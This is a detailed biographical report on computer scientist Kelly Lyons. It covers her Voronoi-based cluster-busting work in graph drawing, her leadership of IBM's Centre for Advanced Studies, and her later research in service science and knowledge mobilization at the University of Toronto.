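# Kelly Lyons: from the IBM Toronto Lab to the University of Toronto Faculty of Information

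## Training in computer science and the doctoral work on graph drawing

Kelly Lyons is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor in the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, with a second academic appointment in computer science. She began with geometric algorithms and later turned to software engineering, service science (the study of how people, technology and organizations create value for one another) and knowledge mobilization (getting research results to people who can use them).

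Lyons headed the Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS) at the IBM Toronto Lab from 2004. IBM had founded the centre in 1990 to bring university research into its products. She joined the Faculty of Information in 2008 and was its associate dean, academic, from 2015 to 2020, then the dean's advisor on the pandemic until 2021. In the first half of 2023 she was an acting vice-dean in the School of Graduate Studies. Later that year she became an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which studies the social effects of AI and other powerful technologies. She was its interim director from January to June 2024.

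Lyons received her PhD in computing and information science from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, in 1994. A CAS fellowship supported part of the research for her thesis, *Cluster Busting in Anchored Graph Drawing*. Her University of Toronto profile page does not list any earlier degrees or a supervisor. Henk Meijer and David Rappaport, who published the main results with her four years later, both worked in the Queen's department, but the paper does not identify either as her supervisor.

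While still a doctoral student, she wrote a textbook with Selim Akl, a Queen's computer scientist who had already published books on parallel sorting and the design of parallel algorithms (Queen's University, *Professor Emeritus*). The dblp bibliography lists Akl and Lyons (1993), *Parallel computational geometry*, as a 215-page Prentice Hall book; a bookseller's entry for *Parallel Computational Geometry* (1992) gives the publication date as August 1992. Computational geometry is the study of algorithms for points, lines and polygons, and the book explains how to divide such work among many processors, some sharing a single memory and others exchanging data over a network. Each chapter covers one geometric problem and compares the parallel algorithms for it in a table. One chapter is on Voronoi diagrams, which also became the main tool of her thesis.

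### The problem of the crowded drawing

In graph drawing, a graph is a network of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Most graph-drawing programs start from a list of nodes and edges and choose a position for everything. Lyons worked on layout adjustment, which changes an existing drawing to make it easier to read while keeping it recognizable. Some nodes in the existing drawing are so close together that users cannot read their labels or tell which edge goes where. Running the original program again might produce a clear drawing, but it could be completely different, and users who knew the old one would have to learn the new one from scratch.

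This was a practical need at IBM. CORDS, the Consortium for Research on Distributed Systems, was a CAS project on applications that run across many connected computers. The *Preface* to an issue of the *IBM Systems Journal* (Hoffnagle, 1994) lists visualization among the project's concerns. Programmers on such a system need to see the network. Its nodes may stand for cities in a country or buildings on a campus, so their positions carry information that a drawing program should preserve. Other drawings came from people who had placed the nodes by hand in a graph editor and remembered where they had put them. *Operation jump start* (Attaluri, Bradshaw and colleagues, 1993), which lists Lyons among its nine authors, describes a prototype that the CORDS team built in 1993. The prototype used early versions of her algorithms to draw both kinds of graph. The project ended in 1995.

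Lyons had introduced her approach a year before the prototype, as sole author, in *Cluster busting in anchored graph drawing* (1992), a paper for CASCON, the annual conference that grew out of CAS. The full account is Lyons, Meijer and Rappaport (1998), *Algorithms for Cluster Busting in Anchored Graph Drawing*. It starts from three criteria that two earlier researchers, Eades and Lai, had set out for a new drawing:

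1. The window, meaning the rectangle that holds the drawing, stays the same.
2. The nodes are more evenly distributed inside the window than before.
3. The general shape of the drawing stays the same.

Eades and Lai had read the third criterion strictly, requiring any node to the left of another, or above it, to remain so. Lyons argued in her thesis that this rule may leave the nodes too little room to separate inside a window of fixed size. She therefore gave up exact preservation and treated the difference between the old and new drawings as a quantity to keep small. "Cluster busting" is her name for spreading the nodes out, and "anchored" refers to keeping them close to the original layout. Her algorithms use only the positions of the nodes and ignore the edges.

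Because the third criterion is a matter of degree, it needs a measure, and so does evenness. The 1998 paper measures evenness using the distance between every two nodes and twice the distance from each node to each side of the window. The smallest of these numbers is the score, and a higher score means a more even layout. Distances to the sides are doubled because Lyons and her co-authors observed that a node looks well placed when it is half as far from a side as from its neighbours. The measure is severe, since a single close pair gives an otherwise well-spaced drawing a low score.

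The simplest measure of difference adds up how far the nodes have moved. In a window of side 1, no node can travel further than the diagonal, √2, so the formula for n nodes is

difference = (sum of the distances moved) / (√2 × n)

which gives 0 if nothing has moved and 1 if every node has crossed from one corner to the opposite one. The paper also uses a measure of relative position, which it takes from work by Goodman and Pollack on sorting points in the plane. For each ordered pair of nodes, count the nodes to the left of the line running from the first to the second, and then see how much these counts change between the drawings. Sliding the whole picture sideways registers as movement under the distance formula and as no change at all under the counting one.

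### The Voronoi algorithm

A Voronoi diagram divides the plane into one region per point, each containing the places closer to that point than to any other. Lyons saw it as a way to limit how far nodes move. A node that stays inside its own region ends up closer to its old position than to the old position of any other node, which is a reasonable guarantee that the drawing will still look familiar. But crowded nodes have tiny regions and cannot get far in one move, so the algorithm repeats the move and gives up the guarantee after the first round.

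1. Compute the Voronoi diagram of the current positions and cut it off at the sides of the window.
2. Find the centroid, or centre of area, of each region.
3. Move every node to the centroid of its own region.
4. Measure the evenness of the result and its difference from the original drawing. If the evenness has reached a chosen threshold, stop and keep the new layout. If the difference has reached its own threshold, stop and go back to the layout of the round before.
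5. Otherwise return to the first step, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The user then accepts the drawing, or changes the thresholds and lets the program continue. Moving a node to the centroid takes it away from nearby borders and towards more distant ones, which spreads clusters out.

For n nodes, computing the diagram takes time proportional to n log n, and finding the centroids takes time proportional to n. The total for t rounds is O(t(n log n + T(n))), where T(n) is the time for the measurements in each round. The closest-pair score and the distances moved are quick to compute, but the left-of-the-line counts take time proportional to n², so on a large graph a program that checks them every round spends longer measuring the drawing than adjusting it.

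An example with two nodes shows how the method works. The nodes start at (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) in a window of side 1. They are 0.1 apart and much farther from the walls, so the evenness score is 0.1. The border between their regions is the vertical line halfway between them, at x = 0.45, which puts the centroids of the left and right regions at x = 0.225 and x = 0.725. After one step the nodes are at these centroids, 0.5 apart. The left node is now 0.225 from its wall. Twice that distance, 0.45, is the smallest of the numbers, so it becomes the new score. The nodes have moved 0.175 and 0.225, a total of 0.4, and dividing by 2√2 gives a difference of about 0.14.

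In the second step, the border shifts to x = 0.475 and the nodes move to 0.2375 and 0.7375. The score rises to 0.475. The difference stays at 0.14 because the left node has moved back towards its starting point by as much as the right node has moved away from its own. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 0.25 and 0.75. Any two nodes that start at different points on this horizontal line will end up at those same two places. If the program runs long enough, the final drawing depends only on the window and the left-to-right order of the original layout.

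The long-run behaviour is harder to establish for larger graphs. Lyons proved in her thesis that the process converges when the nodes start at the vertices of a rectangular grid, but whether it converges from every starting layout was still open when the 1998 paper appeared.

### GeoForce and the experiments

The second algorithm, GeoForce, adapts older methods that treat a graph as a physical system of springs and repelling particles. Every node repels every other node that is closer than an ideal distance, √(area/n), and the sides of the window repel them all. Another force anchors each node by pulling it towards its original position, and this pull grows with the node's distance from that position. A Voronoi diagram still limits movement, so in one step a node may go at most a quarter of the way to the border of its region. Because the forces act between all pairs of nodes, the running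 time is O(t(n² + T(n))). The authors expected GeoForce to be the "smarter" of their two algorithms because it uses the original layout at every step, while the Voronoi algorithm moves nodes towards the centroid without regard to that layout.

To compare the two algorithms, Lyons and colleagues generated random layouts of 25, 50 and 100 nodes, with anywhere from one cluster to as many clusters as nodes. They made 1,000 layouts of each type, ran both for up to 100 rounds and averaged the measurements. Some of the closest-pair scores, rounded, are below. For comparison, a perfect square grid would score 0.2 with 25 nodes and 0.1 with 100.

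| Starting layout | At the start | GeoForce, 1 round | Voronoi, 1 round | GeoForce, 100 rounds | Voronoi, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nodes, 5 clusters of 5 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.115 | 0.168 |
| 100 nodes, 1 cluster | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 100 nodes, 10 clusters of 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| 100 nodes, 50 clusters of 2 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.084 |

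The Voronoi algorithm spreads the nodes faster than GeoForce in every row, but also disturbs the drawing more per round. After one round on 100 nodes, the worst distances-moved figure was 0.042 for the Voronoi algorithm and 0.013 for GeoForce. Both are small compared with 0.37, the average for two unrelated random layouts.

A fairer test is to run each algorithm until the drawings are about equally even and then compare how much each drawing has changed. On that test, GeoForce did better on drawings with a few large clusters, and the Voronoi algorithm did better on those with many small ones. With many small clusters, GeoForce needed so many extra rounds that its repelling forces moved the nodes further from their original positions. The authors recommended the Voronoi algorithm in most cases. They had chosen GeoForce's constants by trying a few values and having one or two people look at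 the results, so a better-tuned version might have led them to recommend GeoForce instead.

One of their illustrations casts doubt on the measures. Starting from a layout of 25 clusters of four nodes, 11 rounds of the Voronoi algorithm gave a drawing that was more even than 20 rounds of GeoForce did, and closer to the original on both measures of difference. Yet they conceded that a human observer might well judge the GeoForce drawing more faithful, because the Voronoi drawing had lost the clusters. A further measure from the thesis, which counts changes in which nodes are neighbours, also favoured GeoForce here. The experiments included no tests with human readers, so they show how the algorithms perform on the chosen measures but not how well they preserve the user's mental picture, which was the purpose of the work.

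### Later criticism and use

In *Visualizing Graphs with Node and Edge Labels*, Yifan Hu of AT&T Labs criticised the same weakness. Hu (2009) wrote that Voronoi cluster busting often needs many iterations and works inside a rectangular box, so in practice the nodes can end up spread uniformly, "bearing little resemblance to the original layout". The two-node example shows this effect on a small scale. Hu suggested that a boundary that follows the outline of the drawing more closely might help.

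The criticism is sound, though Hu was solving a somewhat different problem. Lyons treated nodes as points, and one of her goals was to spread them evenly in a fixed window, with a threshold to stop the process when the drawing had changed too much. Hu wanted to remove every overlap between labels of a given size, which often means continuing well past the point where her threshold would have stopped the process. He preferred PRISM, a method he developed with Emden Gansner, which links neighbouring nodes in a triangulation and gradually lengthens the links between overlapping ones. PRISM keeps the drawing's shape better but lets the drawing grow, which her first criterion rules out.

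*FORBID* (2022) criticizes PRISM because its scaffold misses some overlaps and preserves only the distances between close neighbours. It offers a method that looks for the smallest enlargement of the whole drawing that removes the overlaps. A fast, exact solution to every version of the problem is unlikely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Information Visualization* (2026) cites a result by van Garderen and colleagues that moving square or rectangular symbols as little as possible while keeping their left-right and up-down order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Van Garderen and colleagues also used heuristics. If the symbols are diamonds instead of squares, linear programming, a standard optimization technique, finds the best solution.

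Cluster busting has remained one of the standard methods. *Node Overlap Removal by Growing a Tree* (2016) includes it in a survey of related work, and the graph-drawing program neato has a Voronoi routine that uses the same basic step, repeatedly moving each node to the centre of its region. *Automated Diagram Generation to Build Understanding and Usability* (2020), a paper on drawing diagrams of simulation models, recommends this routine as one of the two most useful included in neato by default and illustrates it on a model with 42 symbols.

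## The IBM Centre for Advanced Studies and her work there

The Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS) helped pay for Lyons's thesis. *Jacob Slonim*, a tribute from the Canadian computer science association CS-Can/Info-Can, credits the computer scientist's leadership in establishing the centre. Companies, universities and governments had run joint applied research centres before. CAS adapted the idea to software, which, according to the *Preface*, meant rethinking how long an idea should take to reach a product, which problems researchers should work on, how to use prototypes and what the funders' policies allowed.

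### From a problem to a product

Joanna Ng, the head of research at CAS from 2008 to 2015, looked back on the original rules for projects when CASCON celebrated its 25th anniversary. As Ng explains in *CAS* (2015), a project had to interest the professor as research and matter to IBM's business, with results in the short to medium term. After identifying a problem, the partners defined the project's scope and formed a team to fit it. They looked for relevant expertise, but they also valued personal contact, because people who had worked together for years trusted one another.

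William & Mary's *Mingzhou Zhou is the recipient of an IBM CAS Research Fellowship* describes how the fellowship worked for one doctoral student, who studied compilers. The professor supervised the student, who did the research as part of a graduate degree. IBM's researchers worked with them, and a technical team at the lab reviewed the project regularly. CAS judged the student's qualifications as well as the research proposal. Practice varied between centres. When IBM opened one in Bangalore, it planned to have fellows spend at least six months in the lab, supervised by its own researchers, according to domain-b's *IBM India Software Labs opens Centre for Advanced Studies* (2003).

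IBM's product development groups put up money, which CAS used to attract matching research grants from the federal and provincial governments. Ng says this gave IBM a lot of research for a small outlay and less of the financial risk. A later centre in Edmonton shared costs similarly. ITBusiness.ca's *IBM opens Centre for Advanced Studies in Edmonton* puts the investment at $1.2 million, from IBM, the Alberta government and the University of Alberta.

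The team was expected to build a prototype, since a working program is better evidence that developers can implement an idea than a paper is. In one early project, researchers from several universities examined a large old software system whose design nobody had properly recorded. They used one method to look for defects, another to reconstruct the documentation of the system's structure, and a third to search the code for recurring patterns. The team then found a way to combine the tools so that others could use them together. IBM's developers still had to turn such a prototype into a product the company could sell and support.

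Lyons helped write the centre's account of its first seven years, *Overview* (Perelgut, Silberman and colleagues, 1997). It reported that more than 150 professors had received CAS funds and that the centre had supported professors and doctoral students from more than 30 universities. It also listed matching students with suitable jobs among the centre's successes. The summary gives no total for students. In 2003 Gabriel Silberman, by then the program director for CAS across IBM, spoke of hundreds of projects and "thousands of students and professors", but he was describing eight centres and did not give separate figures for students and professors.

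### The example of DB2

DB2 is IBM's database software. Administrators of a large database must regularly adjust its use of memory and maintain the indexes that let it find records quickly. Version 8 automated some of this work. It monitored performance, flagged problems and alerted an administrator when it had generated a fix, as CRN's *IBM Touts Self-Management Talents Of New DB2* reported. It also detected the hardware it was running on, to help with configuration. IBM called software that manages itself in this way autonomic computing.

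IBM gave CAS part of the credit. Domain-b reported in 2003 that professors and students from Queen's, Waterloo and York had begun five years earlier to build software that could repair itself with little human help, and that their technology was by then an integral part of DB2. If that is right, the work went from university project to released product in about five years, a reasonable result for a centre that aimed at the short to medium term.

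The engineers' accounts say more about IBM's own laboratories. A tutorial by IBM (2004) says that the first prototype of the Index Advisor, which recommends indexes, dates from 1998 and that the wider project was formed in early 2000. It names seven leaders, all at IBM sites. In a later evaluation of the project, Lightstone, Lohman and colleagues also place it at the Toronto lab and two IBM research centres in the United States. These accounts are compatible with the story about the universities, since IBM staff could have led a project that used university work. But the 2003 report does not identify which features came from the universities, so it is hard to tell how much of the self-managing database CAS produced.

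On the available evidence, Lyons had a limited connection with this work. She co-authored *Self-Managing Technology in IBM DB2 Universal Database* (Zilio, Lightstone and colleagues, 2001), a three-page conference paper. She is not among the seven leaders in the tutorial or the six inventors in *Identifying a Workload Type for a Given Workload of Database Requests* (Horman, Lightstone and colleagues), an IBM Canada patent application on recognizing what kind of work a database is doing. None of these documents credits her with a particular feature.

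### Where the arrangement could fail

Professors needed publications and students needed theses, while IBM needed results it could use in its products. A project could therefore succeed at the university and still be of no use to the company. Choosing problems that suited everyone reduced this risk, but a product group might no longer want the result by the time the research was finished.

Turning research results into products was a weak point for CAS. In November 2008, the year Lyons left, it opened a Technology Incubation Lab to build prototypes close to the quality of finished products. It paid for much of the extra programming with government matching funds for postdoctoral researchers. Ng writes that the lab came from a realization that software development after a successful research project was "absolutely critical" to commercialization. This suggests that good results had been stalling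 for lack of people to develop them. Ng was describing improvements made under Ng's own leadership, and so had some reason to stress the gap, but the explanation is plausible because a student who has finished a thesis has little reason to spend another year making the code robust.

CAS also had to keep persuading IBM that it was worth the money, and Ng (2014) reports in *The Four Languages of Innovation* that budgets tightened every year. Ng defined industrial research as a search for new knowledge to apply to products, processes or services. The centre's measures followed from that definition: patents filed, publications and their citations, prototypes built, and results that went into products.

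Ng links these measures to a rise in publications, from 10 in 2007 to a peak of 154 in 2012, with an average of about 90 a year by 2015. But by Ng's own account CAS adopted the measures in 2013, after the peak, so the dates do not support the link. It is also unclear what counted as a CAS publication. Ten seems low for 2007, when the CASCON proceedings alone were more than 350 pages long, although some of those papers may not have come from CAS projects. The figures are poor evidence that the centre was less productive under Lyons than under her successor.

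The choice of research problems also changed after 2008. IBM began to share its customers' problems and its own business priorities with the professors. From 2009, CAS grouped related projects by theme, such as cloud computing, so that it could combine their results and see what was missing. Ng credits this approach with producing a component of IBM's cloud that manages itself with little human attention. Ng calls the new model collaboration, in contrast to the older "transfer" of research from universities to IBM. CAS mostly followed the older model when Lyons was a student and when she later ran it.

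### Lyons as fellow, researcher, sponsor and head

Lyons described her career at the centre in a profile by KMDI, the University of Toronto's Knowledge Media Design Institute. She became a CAS fellow in 1992, for the last two years of her doctorate, and then worked there as a research staff member and principal investigator. Later she managed a group in DB2 performance, where she sponsored CAS projects and worked with their students. She headed CAS as program director from 2004 until she moved to the university.

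Her involvement began at least a year before the fellowship. DBLP's *Kelly A. Lyons*, a list of her publications up to 2009, begins with a paper on visualization for distributed applications that she and Patrick Finnigan presented at CASCON in 1991.

Lyons was a research staff member. Ng describes that job, before it expanded after 2008, as that of a research coordinator. Lyons also did her own research, which was now on multimedia over networks. In 1995 she published a paper with Rolf Velthuys and Ian Parsons on a service for a multimedia news application. In 1997 she was the second of 17 authors on a survey of the technology needed for distributed multimedia, which appeared in the *IBM Systems Journal* directly after the essay on CAS.

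The move to DB2 put her among the people CAS was meant to serve. A sponsor in a product group had to decide whether a professor's idea was worth the group's money and its developers' time while also delivering a product. KMDI's profile does not date this period or name the projects she sponsored. Her database papers come from 2001 and 2002, and two of them are about ToXgene, a program that generates data from a template in XML, a standard format for structured documents. Such data is useful for testing a database when real data is scarce or confidential. She wrote both papers with John Keenleyside and two University of Toronto researchers, Denilson Barbosa and Alberto Mendelzon.

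She kept publishing as head of CAS, mostly with co-authors. UMBC ebiquity, a research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists several papers she wrote with its members between 2006 and 2008. Some were about the blogs that employees write for one another inside a company. A 2007 paper examined the structure and uses of these blogs, and a 2008 paper drew on them to find experts on a subject. This research was much closer to her later university work on people and organizations than to computational geometry.

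Less information is available about her decisions as head. Ng's history covers the original model and the changes that began in 2008, but nothing specific about the years between 2004 and 2008. The clearest public evidence from that period is a prize.

### The Synergy Award

The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), a Canadian federal research funder, gives its Synergy Awards for Innovation each year to partnerships between universities or colleges and outside organizations. NSERC's *Synergy Awards for Innovation* describes the winners as models of effective partnership. The CAS partnerships in Toronto won the award while Lyons was director, between 2004 and 2008. KMDI's profile does not give the exact year or explain why NSERC chose CAS.

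Lyons told KMDI that the award meant a lot to her because she had been part of CAS since its early days and could share the honour with university colleagues she had known since her doctorate. Preparing the nomination was "a huge amount of work", she said, but the team worked well together and would have been proud of the nomination even if they had lost. She found it "extremely gratifying to see the successes of CAS in print", which is understandable, since it was hard to show what such a centre had achieved. The IBM Toronto Lab also gave Lyons two Outstanding Leadership Awards.

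### Patents

Three United States patents carry the name Kelly Lyons, but only one is clearly hers. *Resolving interdependencies between heterogeneous artifacts in a software system* (Hawkins, Khusial and colleagues, 2014) covers a method for finding which parts of a large software system depend on one another. These dependencies are hard to trace because the parts may be of quite different kinds. Given a list of entry points to the system and one or more search strategies, the method finds the part at each entry point, uses the strategies to gather related parts, works out the dependencies among them and produces a list. A programmer could use the list to check what else a change might affect.

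IBM applied for the patent in May 2007 and received it in April 2014, but the patent is no longer in force. Slonim, who had gone on to found the Faculty of Computer Science at Dalhousie University in 1997, was also one of the seven inventors. He, Lyons and two of the other inventors published a paper in 2009 on the related problem of identifying the components of a software system. CAS did not focus on patents at the time, and began filing about a dozen a year only in 2012.

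The other two patents belong to a company called Wevo. Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, lists them and the IBM patent under one name. Judging by their titles, the 2023 patent covers ways to train models that write summaries, and the 2024 patent covers ways to find and summarize facts in test results. None of the co-inventors listed on the site for these two patents appears among Lyons's co-authors up to 2009. The inventor may well be another Kelly Lyons, and the shared name is not enough evidence to credit the patents to the subject of this report.

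### CASCON

CASCON began as a place for CAS's researchers, students and developers to meet, and grew into an international conference on computer science and software engineering. To keep up with a fast-changing field, the conference added a track for position papers in 2013, so that people could publish an early view of a new technology before they had results to support it. The conference later renamed the track Emerging Technology.

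Lyons has been involved in CASCON for most of its history. She presented her early work on graph drawing there and helped edit the 1994, 1996 and 2007 proceedings. She was head of CAS during the 2007 meeting, held over four days in Richmond Hill, Ontario, and also wrote the summary of its workshops. After she left IBM, she studied the conference itself. *The evolution of the CASCON community* (Hayat and Lyons, 2010) analysed it as a social network, and she later led a project on CAS as a research network.

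Lyons still helps to run CASCON. Researchr's profile of her lists her on the steering committee in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 she was also sponsorship co-chair and a member of the program committee, which reviews papers. She spoke at that year's session for the conference's backers, who included the telecommunications company Telus, the accounting firm PwC and the IEEE Computer Society. She was an author of a 2025 paper on combining datasets to improve automatic detection of abusive language, and of workshops on generative AI in both years. In 2026 she chaired a session on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers.

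## The move to the Faculty of Information and her research there

Lyons left IBM on November 30, 2007, and joined the University of Toronto in January 2008. She explained the decision in a series of blog posts ending with *What has Kelly been up to lately?* (Lyons, 2008). She had wanted to be an academic before she worked at IBM. When she finished her undergraduate degree in 1985, she had a federal scholarship for graduate study that she could defer for two years, and she used the time to work on compilers at the company. When she left for her master's, her manager persuaded her to take a leave of absence instead of resigning, and IBM extended the leave when she began her doctorate. She then returned for another 13 years. Eventually she noticed she had spent half her life with IBM and "decided academia was now or never". The contacts she had made in Canadian universities helped her find a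 post.

She tells much the same story in *Women in IT*, a profile from CWSE-ON, an Ontario program that promotes women in science and engineering. She says there that she had wanted to be a professor since she first set foot on a campus. Her first degree was a BSc in computing and information science from Queen's.

Lyons arrived as an associate professor without tenure and had three years to earn it. The bookseller Schweitzer Online still lists her as an associate professor in its biography for a book published in October 2018. *Evaluating the future of skills, jobs and policies for the post-COVID digital economy*, a research summary for the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funder, dates from after December 2020 and lists her as a professor. She was probably promoted between those dates. Her cross-appointment in the Department of Computer Science allows her to supervise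 master's and doctoral students both there and in the Faculty of Information.

Lyons joined what was then the Faculty of Information Studies and is now the Faculty of Information, or iSchool. Such faculties study how people and institutions create, organize and use information, and how technology changes this, so they cover a wider range of subjects than a computer science department. In an announcement of research grants, the University of Toronto described Lyons's work alongside that of two colleagues. Lynne Howarth was working with the public library on how personal objects and the stories behind them can bring isolated people together, and Leslie Regan Shade was studying young people's privacy online. Lyons has taught information systems, project management and service science at the faculty.

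Lyons wrote that at IBM she changed subject about every half hour because another meeting was starting or someone had sent an urgent message. At the university she answered to fewer people, but she had to decide for herself when to switch and found it harder to tell when a task was finished.

### Service science

Lyons had begun working on service science at CAS and taught a graduate course on it at York University with Ross McKegney, an IBM colleague. She taught a new version in her first term at the University of Toronto. In *Introduction to Service Science*, Lyons (2008) explained that students would choose a service, model it with IBM software, look for new ways to provide it and study how organizations modify the programs behind it.

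IBM and other companies were urging universities to take up the field because services were the fastest-growing part of most economies. Lyons called it "barely-defined" at the time, and researchers did not fully agree even on what a service was. One definition she used was applying skills and knowledge for someone else's benefit. A service system is an arrangement of people, technology and organizations that create value for one another.

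Her examples in KMDI's profile include the University of Toronto and the ordering app of the restaurant chain Pizza Pizza, which connects a customer, a kitchen and a driver. The customer does part of the work by choosing the pizza and giving an address. University students do a much larger share, since a course is worth little to someone who never studies. Service scientists call this shared work co-creation of value.

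The idea is broad enough to cover both a pizza app and a university. In July 2008 Lyons proposed a map of the field that partly shows what the idea leaves out. It sorts research by level (the technology, the way people work, or the business as a whole) and by type of interaction (people with people, people with technology, or technology with technology). Her own research on employees' blogs belongs at the middle level, under people interacting with people, while work on software that lets machines exchange data belongs at the lower levels, under technology interacting with technology. The map includes only research that specifically addresses services, so it excludes general improvements in computing that happen to help a service provider.

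Most theories in the field assumed a for-profit business. Lyons suspected that some of them would not fit non-profit services, and planned to study libraries, museums and health care. Lyons, Lessard and Marks (2011) used a library service as their case in *Integrating social features in service systems*.

She also argued that service science belonged in information schools. In *Service Science in iSchools*, Lyons (2010) compared the skills that service scientists need with those of information professionals, then reviewed which departments taught or researched the subject at universities with an iSchool. Most of the teaching and research was in business schools and engineering departments. Lyons saw this as an opportunity for iSchools, which already combine technology with the study of people and organizations. But it could equally mean that business and engineering schools were meeting the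 demand, and Lyons had a stake in the answer as an iSchool professor building a research program.

Much of her own research in these years was on social tools at work. She told KMDI that organizations had until recently used social media mainly for marketing and branding, but were increasingly using social tools to help their employees work together and to work with partners and clients. She offered one company's online community as an example of this trend, but gave no figures on how common it was. She also thought KMDI would benefit from an online space for its members, but said it would need "a culture in which people spend time in that space with one another" as well as the software. This point is easier to accept, because even a well-designed discussion space is useless if nobody visits it.

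### A framework for describing organizations

In *Characterizing organizations as service systems*, Lyons and Tracy (2012) reviewed the literature and used it to develop a framework for describing any organization as a service system. Lyons and two other co-authors later revised the framework as the Multilayer Service System Framework, in a chapter of a handbook she co-edited.

The revised framework has five layers. The top layer is the service ecosystem, which contains at least two service systems, and the second is the individual system. The third layer is each system's three "architectures", the fourth is the components of each architecture, and the fifth is the types of each component.

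| Architecture | Component | Meaning | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| System environment | Actors | People or groups with aims of their own | Authorities, beneficiaries, competitors |
| System environment | Resources | Things that actors exchange to create value | Tangible or intangible; operand (acted upon, like ore) or operant (acting on other things, like skill) |
| System environment | Networks | Pathways between actors, resources and institutions | Value, governance, resource integration |
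| System activities | Interactions | What actors do along those pathways | Value co-creation, governance, resource integration |
| System activities | Evaluations | Actors' assessments of performance | Quality, productivity, compliance |
| Institutional arrangements | Logics | Actors' intentions and the limits on their reasoning | Cognitive, informational and ethical limits |
| Institutional arrangements | Rules | Social limits on behaviour | Laws, rights, norms |

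The 2012 version separated customers from providers. The revision puts both under beneficiaries, on the grounds that each side offers and gains something. It also adds evaluations to explain how a service system changes over time, as actors judge how an exchange went, adjust their intentions and act differently next time.

An analysis takes 13 steps. The analyst sets a goal and the system's boundaries, goes through the seven components in the order of the table, reviews the three architectures and, if there is more than one system, finishes with the ecosystem. The order matters because it is hard to map interactions before knowing who takes part, or to identify the rules that apply before knowing what people are doing.

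Lyons and her co-authors used public information to try the method on a Canadian mining company that was building an all-electric underground mine. They chose mining because few people think of it as a service. They classed suppliers of machinery and energy as beneficiaries and rival mining companies as competitors. Regulators were mostly interested in evaluating compliance. In one chain of exchanges, the suppliers helped the company run electric machines, which meant less pollution underground and safer conditions for the miners. The company expected production to rise by 20% once the mine was complete.

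Many of the important exchanges were between the company and other organizations. The researchers concluded that an analysis of this kind of business should concentrate on the top two layers. The logics were harder to analyze because the actors' motives varied too much to map, so the researchers assumed that everyone shared the mining company's intentions. This is a large assumption, since a regulator and a machinery supplier want different things from a mine, and showing where such aims conflict would be one of the framework's main uses. The trial shows that the method can produce an orderly description of a company, but not that managers would make better decisions with it. The researchers called for more case studies.

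### The *Handbook of Service Science*

The chapter appeared in *Handbook of Service Science, Volume II* (Maglio, Kieliszewski and colleagues, 2018), which Lyons edited with five others. The publisher released it in October 2018 with a copyright date of 2019. It has 36 chapters by 85 contributors, according to the University of Toronto.

Maglio and colleagues explain in their introduction that service science needed a second volume because the field was changing as smartphones, cloud computing, social platforms, data analytics and AI began to transform business models and public policy. Some contributors had trained in the field from the start, while others had come to it from established disciplines. According to the bookseller Deutsche Buchhandlung, the book's four parts cover people's experience of services, interactions within service systems, the wider ecosystems around them, and challenges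 to the theory. Topics range from the timing of services to whether customers will accept AI when they deal with a company.

Of the six editors, two worked at IBM, two had posts in engineering schools, one taught at a business school, and only Lyons came from an information school. The sample is small, but it is relevant to her argument about iSchools because it fits the pattern she had found in 2010.

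### Knowledge mobilization

CAS had been getting research results to people who could use them since 1990, and at Toronto Lyons studied this process. Mitacs, a Canadian organization that funds research placements with companies, supported one of her projects, with IBM Canada as the partner. The project's premise was that experts from different disciplines and organizations increasingly work together in large networks because it is widely believed that complex problems require it. When, why and how such networks succeed was still debated. The project would study CAS, as a network that had lasted, to understand how collaboration, innovation and the use of research are related. Mitacs does not describe the project's method or report any findings.

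In a related published study, *CASCONet*, Dixin Luo and Lyons (2017) built a dataset about the CASCON conference and made it available to other researchers. They analysed it with topic models, which group words that tend to occur together in documents and treat each group as a subject, then examined how the subjects changed over time and interacted. The results showed how the knowledge that passed through CAS had changed over the years. The conference record is useful evidence of what researchers brought to CASCON, but it cannot show which ideas IBM or anyone else went on to use.

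Lyons also led a larger project, Data-Driven Knowledge Mobilization, Translation & Innovation, with a three-year NSERC grant of $747,000. Her co-investigators were Renée Miller at Toronto, Kellogg Booth at the University of British Columbia and Eleni Stroulia at the University of Alberta. The University of Toronto said they would develop tools to analyse and improve the data people create when they collaborate. The tools were meant to help at every stage, from finding the right people to turning their work into products and services, and the team planned to test them with research networks and companies. A smaller grant, with Dell, funded work to extract information about who is an expert in what. Lyons, Stroulia and colleagues (2016) presented *Data-Driven Knowledge Mobilization* at CASCON.

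### Moving data between knowledge bases

Miller and Lyons also worked together on a more technical problem, converting data from one knowledge base to another. A knowledge base stores facts as links between things, such as a person and the office where that person works. Two organizations may structure the same facts differently, so one cannot simply copy the other's data. *Knowledge Translation* (Ghadiri Bashardoost, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced Kensho, a program that generates rules for the conversion.

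Suppose one knowledge base links each person to an office and each office to a phone number, while another links each person to a contact record that holds the number. A user can tell the program that the phone numbers in the two correspond, but copying only the numbers would lose track of whose they are. A good rule has to follow the links from person to office to number, then create a contact record that joins the same person and number in the second knowledge base. If the first knowledge base also records who manages each office, there is more than one path from person to number, and a program could easily attach the number to the wrong person.

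In its first phase, Kensho examines each knowledge base separately and finds the meaningful connections among its elements. In the second, it uses those connections to interpret the user's correspondences and generates rules that preserve the connections. Because several rules may be possible, it ranks them using heuristics. It writes each rule as a query that a computer can run to transfer the data.

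The researchers tested how Kensho generates and ranks rules in more than 50 settings, some artificial and some from real data. They also used three existing benchmarks to show that it could handle different kinds of conversion. Kensho still needs to be given the initial correspondences. In a later account of the work, Ghadiri Bashardoost, Lyons and Miller discuss how it handles incomplete correspondences and list many open problems, including how to use translation to merge knowledge bases or fill in missing facts.

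### Detecting abusive language

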